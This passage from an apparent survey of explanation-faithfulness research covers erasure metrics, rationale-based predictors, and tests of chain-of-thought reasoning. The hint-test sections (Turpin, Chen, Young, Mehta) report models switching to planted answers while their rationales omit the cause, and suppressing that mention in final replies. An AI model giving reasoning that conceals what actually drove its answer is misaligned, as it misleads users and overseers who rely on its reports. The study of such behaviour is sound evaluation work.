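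AOPC = (1 / (|B| + 1)) · Σₖ [p(y | x) − p(y | x without hₖ)], for k = 0 to |B|,

where B is the set of sizes, hₖ is the highlight at size k, and h₀ is empty. If the five deletions lowered the probability by 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.70, the AOPC would be 1.52 / 6, or 0.25. The average rewards a method for ranking the words well at every size, but it can hide a method that works only for long highlights.

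Comparing two models also requires normalising their scores, because a model's confidence limits how far the probability of its answer can fall. Suppose the model in the example gives "Miyazaki" a probability of 0.30 without the passage. The whole passage then adds 0.60, and the highlight's comprehensiveness of 0.55 is 92% of that. A less confident model might go from 0.60 with the passage to 0.30 without it, and its highlight might score 0.28, which is 93% of the drop. The first highlight looks about twice as good on raw scores, although each accounts for nearly all of the passage's effect.

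Dividing by the effect of the whole passage corrects for this, but the result is unreliable when that effect is close to zero. A model that learned in training who made the film might give "Miyazaki" a probability of 0.90 with the passage and 0.88 without it. No highlight in the passage can explain that answer, and a tester should report this instead of dividing by 0.02.

### When deletion misleads

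Many question-answering models select a span from the passage instead of choosing from a list, so they can't give the right answer once the text containing it is deleted. If the highlight is the opening sentence, deleting it removes the words "Hayao Miyazaki", and their probability falls from 0.90 to 0. The highlight then gets the highest possible score, regardless of what the model used to choose the answer. It would get the same score if the model had simply returned the first personal name as it would if the model had matched the film to the question. The passage has only three sentences, so even a sentence chosen at random would get that score a third of the time.

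Sufficiency has the opposite problem, because a highlight can score badly when it leaves out the answer. If the highlight is "film" and "written", the model cannot select "Hayao Miyazaki" from it, so it gets the worst possible score even if both words were decisive.

A fairer test leaves the name in place and deletes the rest of the highlight. If the opening sentence were cut to "Hayao Miyazaki", a model that relied on "film" and "written" should become much less confident, while the first-name model would still return Miyazaki. Replacing the name with a false one, as *Cited but Unused* does, shows whether the answer came from the passage but not which other words the model relied on.

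An accurate highlight can also score too low on comprehensiveness. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) includes a claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages and a text that supports it twice. One sentence says that she married four times, and the next says how the first three marriages and the last one ended. If a model relied on the first sentence, deleting it might not change the model's output, because the model could use the second instead.

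Some answers depend on evidence being absent, and a highlight can't mark absent text. Glockner and colleagues trained BERT on MultiRC, where the model reads a passage and labels a proposed answer to a question as true or false. When they deleted all the sentences that people had marked as evidence, the model still labelled 81.8% of the false answers correctly, but only 28.4% of the true ones. It apparently labels an answer false when it finds nothing to support it.

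### What ERASER found

Three of ERASER's datasets, BoolQ, MultiRC and CoS-E, contain questions. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about long Wikipedia articles. None of the three requires the model to select a span, so deleting text never removes the answer from the model's options. DeYoung and colleagues compared highlights from attention, gradients and LIME, a method that runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results. The table gives their AOPC scores.

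| Highlight | BoolQ comp. | BoolQ suff. | MultiRC comp. | MultiRC suff. | CoS-E comp. | CoS-E suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.080 | 0.217 |
| Gradients | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.077 | 0.064 | 0.124 | 0.226 |
| LIME | 0.028 | −0.154 | 0.213 | −0.079 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.224 |

The BoolQ scores are of little use for judging the highlights. The articles were too long for BERT, so the researchers used a simpler model, which had an F1 of only 0.471, about what guessing would achieve. Even random words had an excellent sufficiency score of 0.005, probably only because the model's answer hardly depended on the article.

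On MultiRC and CoS-E, attention was barely more comprehensive than random words, gradients did somewhat better, and LIME did best by far. But LIME has an advantage because it chooses words by altering the input and observing the effect, which is also how the test scores them. Its lead shows that it predicts the effects of deletions well, which is evidence of faithfulness only if those effects reveal what the model relied on in the intact text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2025) extends LIME and a related method to models that generate text from long inputs, and reports that the results can be more faithful than models' explanations of themselves.

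Agreement with people showed the opposite pattern. DeYoung and colleagues scored each method on how highly it ranked the words that people had marked, with 1 for a perfect ranking. On MultiRC, attention scored 0.244, gradients 0.224 and LIME 0.208. On CoS-E, LIME scored 0.544, below the 0.594 for random words. Choosing the method with the most sensible-looking highlights would therefore have meant choosing attention, the least comprehensive of the three.

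### Single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases

A similar tension appears between different kinds of highlight. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans. The top item is one token in the first case, two in the second and often more in the third, and deleting more text does more damage. To make the comparison fairer, they counted the distinct tokens in the top span pairs for each example and allowed the other kinds the same number.

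They tested BERT and BART on SNLI, where the model judges how two sentences are related, and on FEVER, where it checks a claim against evidence. They scored the text by attention, gradients and Shapley values (a word's average contribution across many subsets of the input), which made twelve comparisons across the two models and two datasets. They recorded how often an edit changed the model's prediction, rather than recording probabilities.

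Across twelve comparisons, single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven and token pairs in five. Span pairs had the best sufficiency in seven but never the best comprehensiveness. Both kinds of pair matched human annotations better than single tokens, which often matched them worse than a random selection did. Sun and colleagues conclude that the most faithful highlights may be less plausible to people.

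Part of this trade-off arises because people write and read in phrases. A span pair for the Miyazaki question would join "the film howl's moving castle" in the question to "Howl's Moving Castle" in the passage. Some of those eight words, such as "the", probably contribute nothing to the answer. A single-token method can instead highlight the eight words that most affect the prediction. People prefer the phrases because they can read them, so a designer may reasonably accept lower comprehensiveness, as long as the display doesn't imply that every shaded word mattered.

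Neither dataset contains questions, and both models are small. The results probably apply best to questions that a model answers by matching them to one part of a passage, because the input also has two parts to link.

### Whether highlights reveal the use of a passage

Deletion tests don't compare a highlight with a known correct one. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases that allow this comparison. One question asks where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The model's stored answer is Newport, but the passage gives Ankara, so the model's answer shows which source it used. Other cases use either a passage about a different subject or two passages with competing answers.

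The researchers tested five models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on four datasets, using four kinds of highlight:

- Feature ablation replaces one token at a time with a blank and records the change in the answer's score.
- Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from an entirely blank input to the real one.
- The attention method shows the weights of the most influential head in the last layer.
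- MechLight, which they designed, searches every layer for the head that most favours the model's answer over a rival answer, then shows that head's weights.

Sun and colleagues measured how much the five highest scores in the passage reduced uncertainty about which source the model had used. When a single passage contradicted the model's memory, feature ablation typically removed 19.8% of the uncertainty and MechLight 16.5%, while integrated gradients and attention each removed about 9%. Sun and colleagues found the low figures for integrated gradients and attention surprising because both methods score high on the usual tests of faithfulness. When they used two passages and asked which one the answer came from, MechLight removed 24.9% and feature ablation 17.9%.

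The results also depended on position. In long inputs, feature ablation and integrated gradients favoured the later passage, while the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one, even after the researchers swapped the passages. A user comparing two documents could therefore mistake a document's position in the prompt for its influence.

The results may be weak partly because a method can rank the words of one input correctly without showing how much the passage mattered overall, a problem AT2 seems to have. The researchers also scaled each set of scores to add up to 1, which discards their absolute size.

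MechLight's lead should also be treated with some caution. It selects a head that favours the passage's answer when the model used the passage, and one that favours the remembered answer when the model used its memory, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from this selection. MechLight also requires a rival answer for comparison, and there may be none in the ordinary case, where the passage and the model's memory agree.

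### Damaged inputs

The main objection to all these tests is that the edited inputs are unlike anything the model saw in training. Deleting four words makes a passage ungrammatical, and keeping only four leaves a list of isolated words. The answer may become less probable because the text is strange, even if the model used no information from the missing words. In 2018, however, Shi Feng and colleagues found that models often stay confident about questions cut down to a word or two. Sun and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar inputs may explain why feature ablation gave such variable results in their study of passages.

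A random baseline helps because random edits also damage the text. It doesn't remove the problem, since deleting a verb or name may disrupt a sentence more than deleting "the" or "was", even if the model used none of these words. Deleting whole sentences usually leaves more natural text than deleting scattered words, although a later "she" may lose the name it refers to.

In 2023, Zhixue Zhao and Nikolaos Aletras proposed a gentler edit that hides only part of each word's vector, with the size of that part depending on the word's score. This avoids having to either keep or delete each word entirely. But a partly hidden vector is just as unlike the inputs the model was trained on as a missing word is, so the objection still applies. Replacing words with plausible alternatives produces natural text, but the new words add information that may itself change the answer.

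Retraining addresses the objection more directly. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR, a method that deletes the highlighted parts from every training example, trains a new model on what remains and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on incomplete inputs, their strangeness can no longer explain the loss. However, the result may not show what the original model relied on, because the new model can learn to use different words. If "film" were missing from every example, the new model might learn to rely on "animated" and stay accurate, even if the original had depended entirely on "film".

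Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Comparing four highlighting methods at ERASER's five sizes would take 20 training runs, and more if each were repeated with different random seeds. DeYoung and colleagues instead reused the existing model, which avoids the extra computation and tests the model being explained, but leaves the test open to the objection.

### Answering only from the highlight

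Designers can avoid the problem of damaged inputs by building a model that never sees anything except the highlight when it answers. Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola proposed such a system in 2016, with a selector that reads the whole text and marks some words, and a predictor that receives only those words. Both parts train together to predict the correct label. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, use a version with the penalty

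Ω(z) = λ₁ · max(0, |z|/L − d) + λ₂ · Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁| / (L − 1),

where L is the length of the text, zₜ is 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it doesn't, and |z| is the number of words it keeps. The first part penalises highlights that exceed a chosen share d of the text, and the second penalises scattered ones.

Keeping or dropping a word is an all-or-nothing choice, so ordinary gradient training doesn't work and the system relies on reinforcement learning. Jain and colleagues found this unstable. The selector tended to keep everything or nothing, and on one set of film-review sentences the F1 score ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 depending on the random seed. They therefore designed FRESH, which trains the parts separately:

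1. Train an ordinary model on the full text, and score each word by its attention weights or gradients.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring run of consecutive words, up to a fixed share of the text.
3. Train a new predictor that sees only the text from step 2, and use the same procedure for new examples.

On MultiRC, FRESH reached an F1 of 0.67 using a fifth of each passage, compared with 0.68 for a model given the full passages and 0.64 for the best version of Lei's system. The scores in step 1 don't have to be faithful, because the final predictor is a separate model. That model receives the selected words as plain text and computes new vectors for them, so the vectors can't carry information from the rest of the passage.

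This design guarantees that no other words in the passage influenced the predictor directly, but not that the predictor used the words it received. On MultiRC, the predictor also receives the question and the proposed answer, and it may rely on those or on knowledge stored in its parameters.

A system can display the same kind of highlight without any such guarantee. In *FiD-Ex*, Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues (2021) trained a model that reads a whole passage with numbered sentences, writes its answer and then lists the numbers of the supporting sentences. The model can't invent evidence, since every sentence it cites comes from the passage, but the highlight is post hoc. A tester has to check what text the answering component received, because the highlights from the two kinds of system may look identical.

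When a predictor is guaranteed to use only the highlighted text, the highlights can reveal shortcuts that its accuracy does not. Glockner and colleagues built a model that tries to answer from each sentence separately and keeps the answer from the sentence that makes it most confident. Without any training on human highlights, it was 66.8% accurate on MultiRC, compared with 67.7% for BERT with the full passage. MultiRC's annotators had marked at least two sentences as necessary for every question. A model that sees one sentence cannot combine facts from two, so it must have found shortcuts. The selected sentences often shared many words with the question or the proposed answer. These highlights are faithful to the predictor, and a developer can use them to find its shortcuts because they show that it answered without a good reason.

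These explanations may not convince users, though. Jain and colleagues asked people to judge MultiRC answers from the selected text alone. Participants were right 69% of the time with the consecutive words FRESH selected, 65% with a random run of words, and 87% with text that other people had marked.

The selector remains unexplained, like the translation stage in a system that uses a solver. If it followed the first-name rule, it could pass on only "Hayao Miyazaki", leaving the predictor no other name to choose. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not explain why it selected a particular piece of text or how the predictor used it. In Glockner and colleagues' model, the same network selects and predicts, so each choice is at least partly explained by the selected sentence producing the most confident answer. Why it did so is as hard to explain as any other neural network's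 prediction.

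## Testing rationales by changing the question or the reasoning

Erasure tests delete the input words that an explanation marks, but a written rationale doesn't mark any. Researchers instead change the question and check whether the rationale mentions what changed the answer, or they change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes too. Some newer tests compare the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the rationale, or alter the model itself.

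### Adding a hint

Suppose someone asks a model who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*, and it chooses "Hayao Miyazaki" from a list. They ask again, adding the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is Diana Wynne Jones." The model now chooses Jones and explains that she wrote *Howl's Moving Castle*. The professor's opinion apparently changed the answer, but the rationale doesn't mention it.

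Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They biased models towards particular answers, for instance by suggesting one or by making "A" the correct option in every worked example. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought didn't mention the cause. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

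Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Keep the run only if the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Have a judge decide whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

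The hints changed the answer in this way 10,276 times, not counting a sixth kind of hint that only reordered the options. Young judged these cases in two ways. In the main method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method searched the chains for telltale phrases and sent only those with no such phrases to a panel of three models. The table gives the percentage of chains that each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

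| What the hint told the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags in the question give this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All hints | 69.7 | 82.6 |

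By Sonnet's judgments, the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were almost unrelated to model size. The choice of judge affects the rankings of hints and models as well as the overall level. The professor hint had the second-lowest rate under one method and the highest under the other. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models under Sonnet, with 68.3%, but first under the other method, with 98.9%.

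The wording of the hints probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of them in Young's study, compared with 39% in the study by Chen's group. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. The rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

The result also depends on which text the judge reads. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but in 28.6% of their final replies. The hint appeared in 93.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning traces and in none of its replies. Young calls this suppression, although a short reply omits most of the reasoning anyway. In either case, a user who sees only the reply usually won't learn about the hint.

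Asking models to report hints does not solve the problem. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) told 11 models to check each question for hints and report any they found. In the main experiment, they reported the hint every time there was one, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. In a separate comparison, the instruction lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models more likely to follow the hints.

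Those false reports also weaken another of Mehta's results. Without the instruction, models mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of trials, but when Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes about 99% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But a model that readily reports hints that aren't there might also answer yes to such a leading question. The 20.7% is also not comparable with Young's rates, because it includes trials in which the hint didn't influence the model's answer.

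### Correcting for answers that would have changed anyway

A model may change its answer when asked the question again, even if the hint had no effect. The test then counts a rationale as unfaithful for correctly leaving out the hint.

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions with four options each, first without a hint and then with one. These numbers are invented:

| Result of the second run | Questions |
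|---|---|
| Same answer as before | 720 |
| Changed to the hinted option | 200 |
| Changed to one of the other two options | 80 |

Of the 200 rationales for hinted answers, 80 mention the hint, a raw rate of 40%. Another 80 answers changed to options that no hint recommended, about 40 for each option. If about 40 answers would also have changed to the hinted option by chance, the hint caused only about 160 of the 200 changes. If all 80 rationales that mention the hint belong to these 160 changes, the corrected rate is 80/160, or 50%.

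The correction matters most for weak hints. If only 60 answers had changed to the hinted option and 20 rationales mentioned the hint, the raw rate would be 33%. Subtracting the same 40 chance changes would leave 20 caused by the hint, for a corrected rate of 100%. With so few real changes, neither rate is reliable. Young's reordering hint produced only 186 changes in 5,976 runs, and some of those may well have happened by chance.

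A better control is to run the question again with a neutral sentence in place of the hint and count how often the answer changes to the option the hint suggested. Young set the model to give its most probable output, which reduces random variation between runs. A control is still needed, because any added sentence might change the answer when two options are nearly tied.

### Editing the question itself

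Hints are artificial cues, so they reveal little about how a model explains its answers to ordinary questions. In 2023, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues proposed inserting words into the input instead. Yuan and colleagues used this test on G-TEx, counting a rationale as unfaithful if it omitted an inserted word that changed the answer. Atanasova's group also built new inputs from the reasons in a rationale and checked whether the model gave the same answer.

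The insertion test counts only complete changes of answer. With two possible answers, an insertion that lowers the probability of "Miyazaki" from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the answer, while one that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.55 does not. The test would therefore penalise a rationale for omitting the first word but not the second, even though the second had a much larger effect. A rationale that repeated the whole input would also pass every time.

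In 2024, Noah Siegel and colleagues addressed both problems by using the change in probability. They measure it by the total variation distance,

d = ½ Σ |p(y) − p′(y)|, summed over every possible answer y,

where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the insertion. The two insertions above have distances of 0.02 and 0.40. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the rationale mentions the inserted word. A model scores well if it mentions influential words and leaves out unimportant ones, so repeating the whole input no longer helps.

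Single words are still a poor match for the reasons people give, so Katie Matton and colleagues (2025) edit concepts, such as a person's gender or a patient's symptom. They have a language model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one of them changed or removed. They estimate how much each concept affects the answers and compare this with how often the rationales cite it as a reason. On questions designed to reveal social bias, they found that rationales could hide the influence of a person's identity. The method depends on the rewriting model changing only the intended concept, which is difficult when concepts are related. For example, changing a patient's age may make some diagnoses less likely even if the model has no bias about age.

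All these edits test whether a rationale mentions a factor, but not whether it describes the factor's role correctly.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

When a chain of thought comes before the answer, researchers can edit the chain without changing the question. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tried four such edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), illustrating them with the question "5! equals what?", which a model answers by writing out 1×2×3×4×5 and then the product, 120.

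| Edit | In the example | If the answer depends on the content of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer | Keep only "5! = 1×2×3×4×5" | The answer often changes |
| Put a mistake in one step and let the model continue | Write that the product is 100 | The answer becomes 100 |
| Replace the reasoning with filler | Show only rows of dots | The answer often changes |
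| Reword the beginning and let the model continue | Write "1 times 2 times 3 times 4 times 5" | The answer stays at 120 |

The filler test checks whether a model benefits only from the extra computation that a longer text allows. The rewording test checks whether the exact words encode information that a reader can't see. Lanham and colleagues found evidence against both explanations of why chains of thought improve accuracy.

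According to a summary of the work, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, cutting and corrupting the reasoning changed the answers most on AQuA and LogiQA, which test algebra and logic. It changed them least on ARC and OpenBookQA, which contain science questions that a model may answer from memory. On most tasks, larger and more capable models depended less on their written reasoning. A more capable model can often answer an easy question without writing out any reasoning, so this doesn't necessarily mean that its explanations were worse.

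Similarly, a model that remembers the value of 5! will answer "120" however much of its written multiplication is cut, so it didn't need to write the multiplication. A post hoc rationale like this can still accurately report how the model reached its answer, but it would fail these tests. They measure how far the answer depends on the written text, which is only part of what faithfulness means for a chain of thought.

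An inserted mistake can also mislead a tester if the model corrects it, because the answer then stays the same even though the model used every step. The tester should therefore read what the model writes after the mistake.

Training or prompting a model to answer a question in smaller pieces can make it rely more on its written reasoning. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), the model answers simpler sub-questions and combines the results. Corrupting this kind of reasoning changed the answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought.

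### Steps that do not affect the answer

Editing one step at a time shows which parts of a chain of thought matter. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts a single step and removes everything after it, so that the model can't recover by continuing correctly. The paper repeats this at up to five positions to find where a step has the most influence, which it calls the "reasoning horizon". It uses only chains that led to correct answers, so its results may not apply to the reasoning behind errors.

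Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models with a method that requires only API access. They measured necessity by removing one sentence of the reasoning at a time and recording how often the answer changed, and sufficiency by showing the model each sentence alone and recording how often it still reached the same answer. The table gives some of their results for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

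| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning genuine if it has high necessity and low sufficiency, and decorative if its steps don't matter and it doesn't improve accuracy. Kimi-K2.5's reasoning fits neither description. The model answered 96% of the mathematics problems correctly with a chain of thought and 2% without one, yet removing any single step rarely changed its answer. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding, meaning that the model needs to write some reasoning but no particular step is essential.

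Another explanation is that the steps repeat one another. If a chain contains "12 − 4 = 8" and then "8 × 3 = 24", removing the first step leaves the 8 in the second. Each step might have mattered when the model wrote it, but the finished chain repeats its information elsewhere. Erasure tests have the same problem when a passage gives the same evidence twice.

In the sufficiency test, Kimi-K2.5 reached its usual answer from a single sentence of its reasoning 91% of the time, even though it could solve hardly any problems without reasoning. Some of those sentences probably contained the answer. In other cases, the model may have started reasoning again, and the test would then measure the new reasoning as well as the old.

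Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high necessity of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The comparison with Grok-4, whose reasoning mode had a necessity of 15.7%, only weakly supports this. They classified Grok-4 by how it behaved, and its developer, xAI, has not disclosed whether it used such training. For some closed models, the steps that an API returns may also be a summary or a second explanation, in which case removing them doesn't test the full chain of thought.

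The effect of removing a step also depends on the question. For three of the models whose reasoning had seemed decorative, removing a step changed the answer 28–35% of the time on reviews that mixed praise and criticism, compared with 3–18% on reviews with a single clear cue. Telling one of these models, DeepSeek-V3.2, to explain why each step was necessary lengthened its reasoning but raised necessity only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

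### Comparing what the answer and the rationale drew on

Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank proposed CC-SHAP, a test that leaves the rationale unedited. It compares how much each input word contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues' feature importance test has a similar aim, but CC-SHAP uses Shapley values and requires no retraining.

Let a be the list of contributions to the answer and r the list of contributions to the rationale. The score is their cosine similarity,

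(a · r) / (‖a‖ ‖r‖),

which ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose that a rationale about the film and the novel draws on "film", "written" and "Miyazaki" with contributions of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answer draws on the same words with contributions of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the score is 0.93. For a model that uses the first-name rule, the contributions to the answer might be 0, 0.1 and 0.9, and the score would be 0.22. The low score would reveal that the answer came almost entirely from the name while the rationale came mostly from the other words.

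Like the insertion tests, CC-SHAP can't detect a rationale that draws on the right words but misstates their role. Computing Shapley values also requires running the model many times on altered inputs, which is slow, and the model may behave differently on these unfamiliar inputs than on ordinary ones.

### Making the model forget a step

The tests so far leave the model unchanged. Tutek and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, change its parameters instead. Deleting a sentence from the prompt doesn't remove the knowledge behind it, and the model may still use that knowledge to answer. Their method, faithfulness through unlearning reasoning steps (FUR), works as follows:

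1. Have the model answer with and without a chain of thought, and keep the question only if the answers match.
2. Train a copy of the model to make one step of the chain less probable, while limiting changes to its other behaviour.
3. Ask the copy for an answer without a chain of thought.
4. If the answer has changed, count the step as faithful. Repeat with a new copy for each step.

Suppose a model answers "Miyazaki" and its reasoning chain includes the step "Jones wrote the novel, not the film". If the answer changes after the model unlearns this step, the original answer probably depended on that knowledge. A chain counts as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer. This standard is generous for long chains, because a ten-step chain can pass even if unlearning only one of the steps has that effect.

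In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek and colleagues tested four models on five multiple-choice datasets and found that making a model unlearn key reasoning steps could often change its answer. When the altered models wrote new chains of thought, these largely supported different answers, so the unlearning had apparently changed more than the final choice.

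This is stronger evidence of a link to the model's computation than editing the prompt can provide. But the method can find only influences that appear in the chain. If a hint determined the answer but isn't in the chain, there is no step about the hint to unlearn. The method also suits factual knowledge better than arithmetic, because suppressing a number or a plus sign may damage many unrelated calculations.

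A more serious objection is that unlearning may change the answer just by damaging the model. Mitsuhashi and colleagues reported in 2026 that unlearning shuffled text also changes the score. Shuffled text doesn't state a reasoning step, so at least part of the score may come from something other than the knowledge in that step. A tester should therefore unlearn a shuffled version of each step as a control and count only the additional effect of unlearning the real step.

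### Does omitting a hint make a rationale unfaithful?

Hint tests have produced most of the evidence that chains of thought are unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this evidence doesn't distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A short text can't describe everything in a transformer's computation, so a chain of thought may accurately report some causes of an answer and leave out others.

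In hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the relevant chains didn't mention the hint. Replacing these chains with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% in one. Of the Llama-3.2-3B chains that could be put through the unlearning test, at least half contained a faithful step. Many chains that omitted the hint therefore still affected the answer or expressed knowledge that the answer depended on.

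Next, they sampled 128 responses per question to see whether the hint would eventually appear. If n of the responses switched to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the probability of finding at least one mention among k responses is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, this probability reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16, though it stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that the models often used the hint without having room to mention it.

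The increase is weak evidence for that, because the formula's value rises with k whenever any response mentions the hint. If 10 of 100 responses mention it, the probability of at least one mention is 10% for one response and about 84% for sixteen. Zaman and Srivastava reply that purely random mentions should produce similar growth for every hint, whereas the curves for two subtler hints stayed almost flat. But a curve also stays flat if the responses almost never mention the hint. In any case, a user normally reads one response, so it helps them little that another might have mentioned the hint.

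Their best argument comes from mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let x be the question, xₕ the question with the hint, c the chain written without the hint and cₕ the chain written with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

In the Miyazaki example, suppose the model gives "Jones" a probability of 0.10 with the original question and chain. Adding the professor's opinion to the question but keeping the original chain raises the probability to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Keeping the original question but using the chain that the model wrote after seeing the opinion raises it from 0.10 to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35. Much of the professor's influence passes through the chain, even though the chain never mentions the professor.

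For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects clearly different from zero in all three small models, so the chains were not purely post hoc. But they still misled readers about why the model changed its answer, since a reader told that Jones wrote the novel would not suspect that a professor's opinion had produced that argument.

Lack of space also doesn't explain every omission, since the chains that left out the hint in the study by Chen's group tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava's counts are uncertain too. Only 36% of the mentions their automated judge flagged were real, and it found only 31% of all real mentions. But they reached the same conclusions when they repeated the dot and unlearning tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words.

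Much of this dispute depends on what the tester wants to know. An auditor looking for hidden influences would count an omitted hint as a failure, whether the rationale is called unfaithful or incomplete. But a tester who wants to know whether the written steps contributed to the answer needs a different test.

### Do the tests measure anything beyond consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because most of them compare a model's outputs on related inputs and none has access to the true reasons for an answer. In support, they show that different tests often give conflicting results for the same rationales.

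A model's answer can be consistent with its rationale even when the rationale gives a false reason. Suppose a model picks the first name in the passage, writes a rationale about the film and the novel to support it, and then copies the name from the rationale into its answer. If someone changes "Miyazaki" to "Suzuki" in the rationale, the answer changes to "Suzuki". The model passes the test, although it picked the original name before writing the rationale, and only because that name came first in the passage.

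One reply is to check the tests on cases where the correct result is known, and Zaman and Srivastava have also built a benchmark for this. They edit a model so that one chain of thought should be more faithful than another, then check whether each test ranks the two correctly. However, a test that works on artificial edits may not work as well on a model's ordinary reasoning.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat a faithful chain of thought as one kind of self-consistency, in which a model's description of its behaviour matches how it behaves on other inputs. They argue that developers should train for it. On this view, a test is not flawed because it measures consistency. A description that holds across many inputs would also help people predict the model's answers, which is close to simulatability.

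The argument is persuasive for descriptions that cover a wide range of inputs. If the rationale about the film and the novel were true, the model should still answer "Miyazaki" when the sentence about Jones comes first, but a model that picks the first name would not. The usual tests, however, change only one hint or one step, and a false rationale can easily pass them. An inconsistency is therefore good evidence against a rationale, but passing a single test is only weak evidence for it.

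### When one measure improves and another doesn't

If the tests measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, designed a framework called FaithMATE to check this:

1. Sample several chains of thought for each question.
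2. Score them on one measure.
3. Train the model on the highest-scoring chain, or train it to prefer that chain to the lowest-scoring one.
4. Score new chains from the trained model on all the measures.

Sun and colleagues used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and questions from OpenBookQA and LogiQA. Their measures included all four of Lanham's edits, CC-SHAP and two versions of the unlearning score. They left out hint tests because the results depend so much on how the judge identifies a mention of the hint.

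For the four edits, they compared 72 combinations on each dataset, varying the model, the training method, the measure used as the training target and the other measure checked for improvement. Training on one measure improved the other in 45 combinations on OpenBookQA and 51 on LogiQA, or two-thirds overall. That is more than the half one might expect by chance, but far fewer than if the measures were interchangeable.

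The table shows scores for Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA. Each score is the average drop in the probability of the original answer after the edit. Higher is better in the first three columns, and zero is best for rewording.

| Training target | Cut short | Mistake | Filler | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Cut short | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
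| Filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
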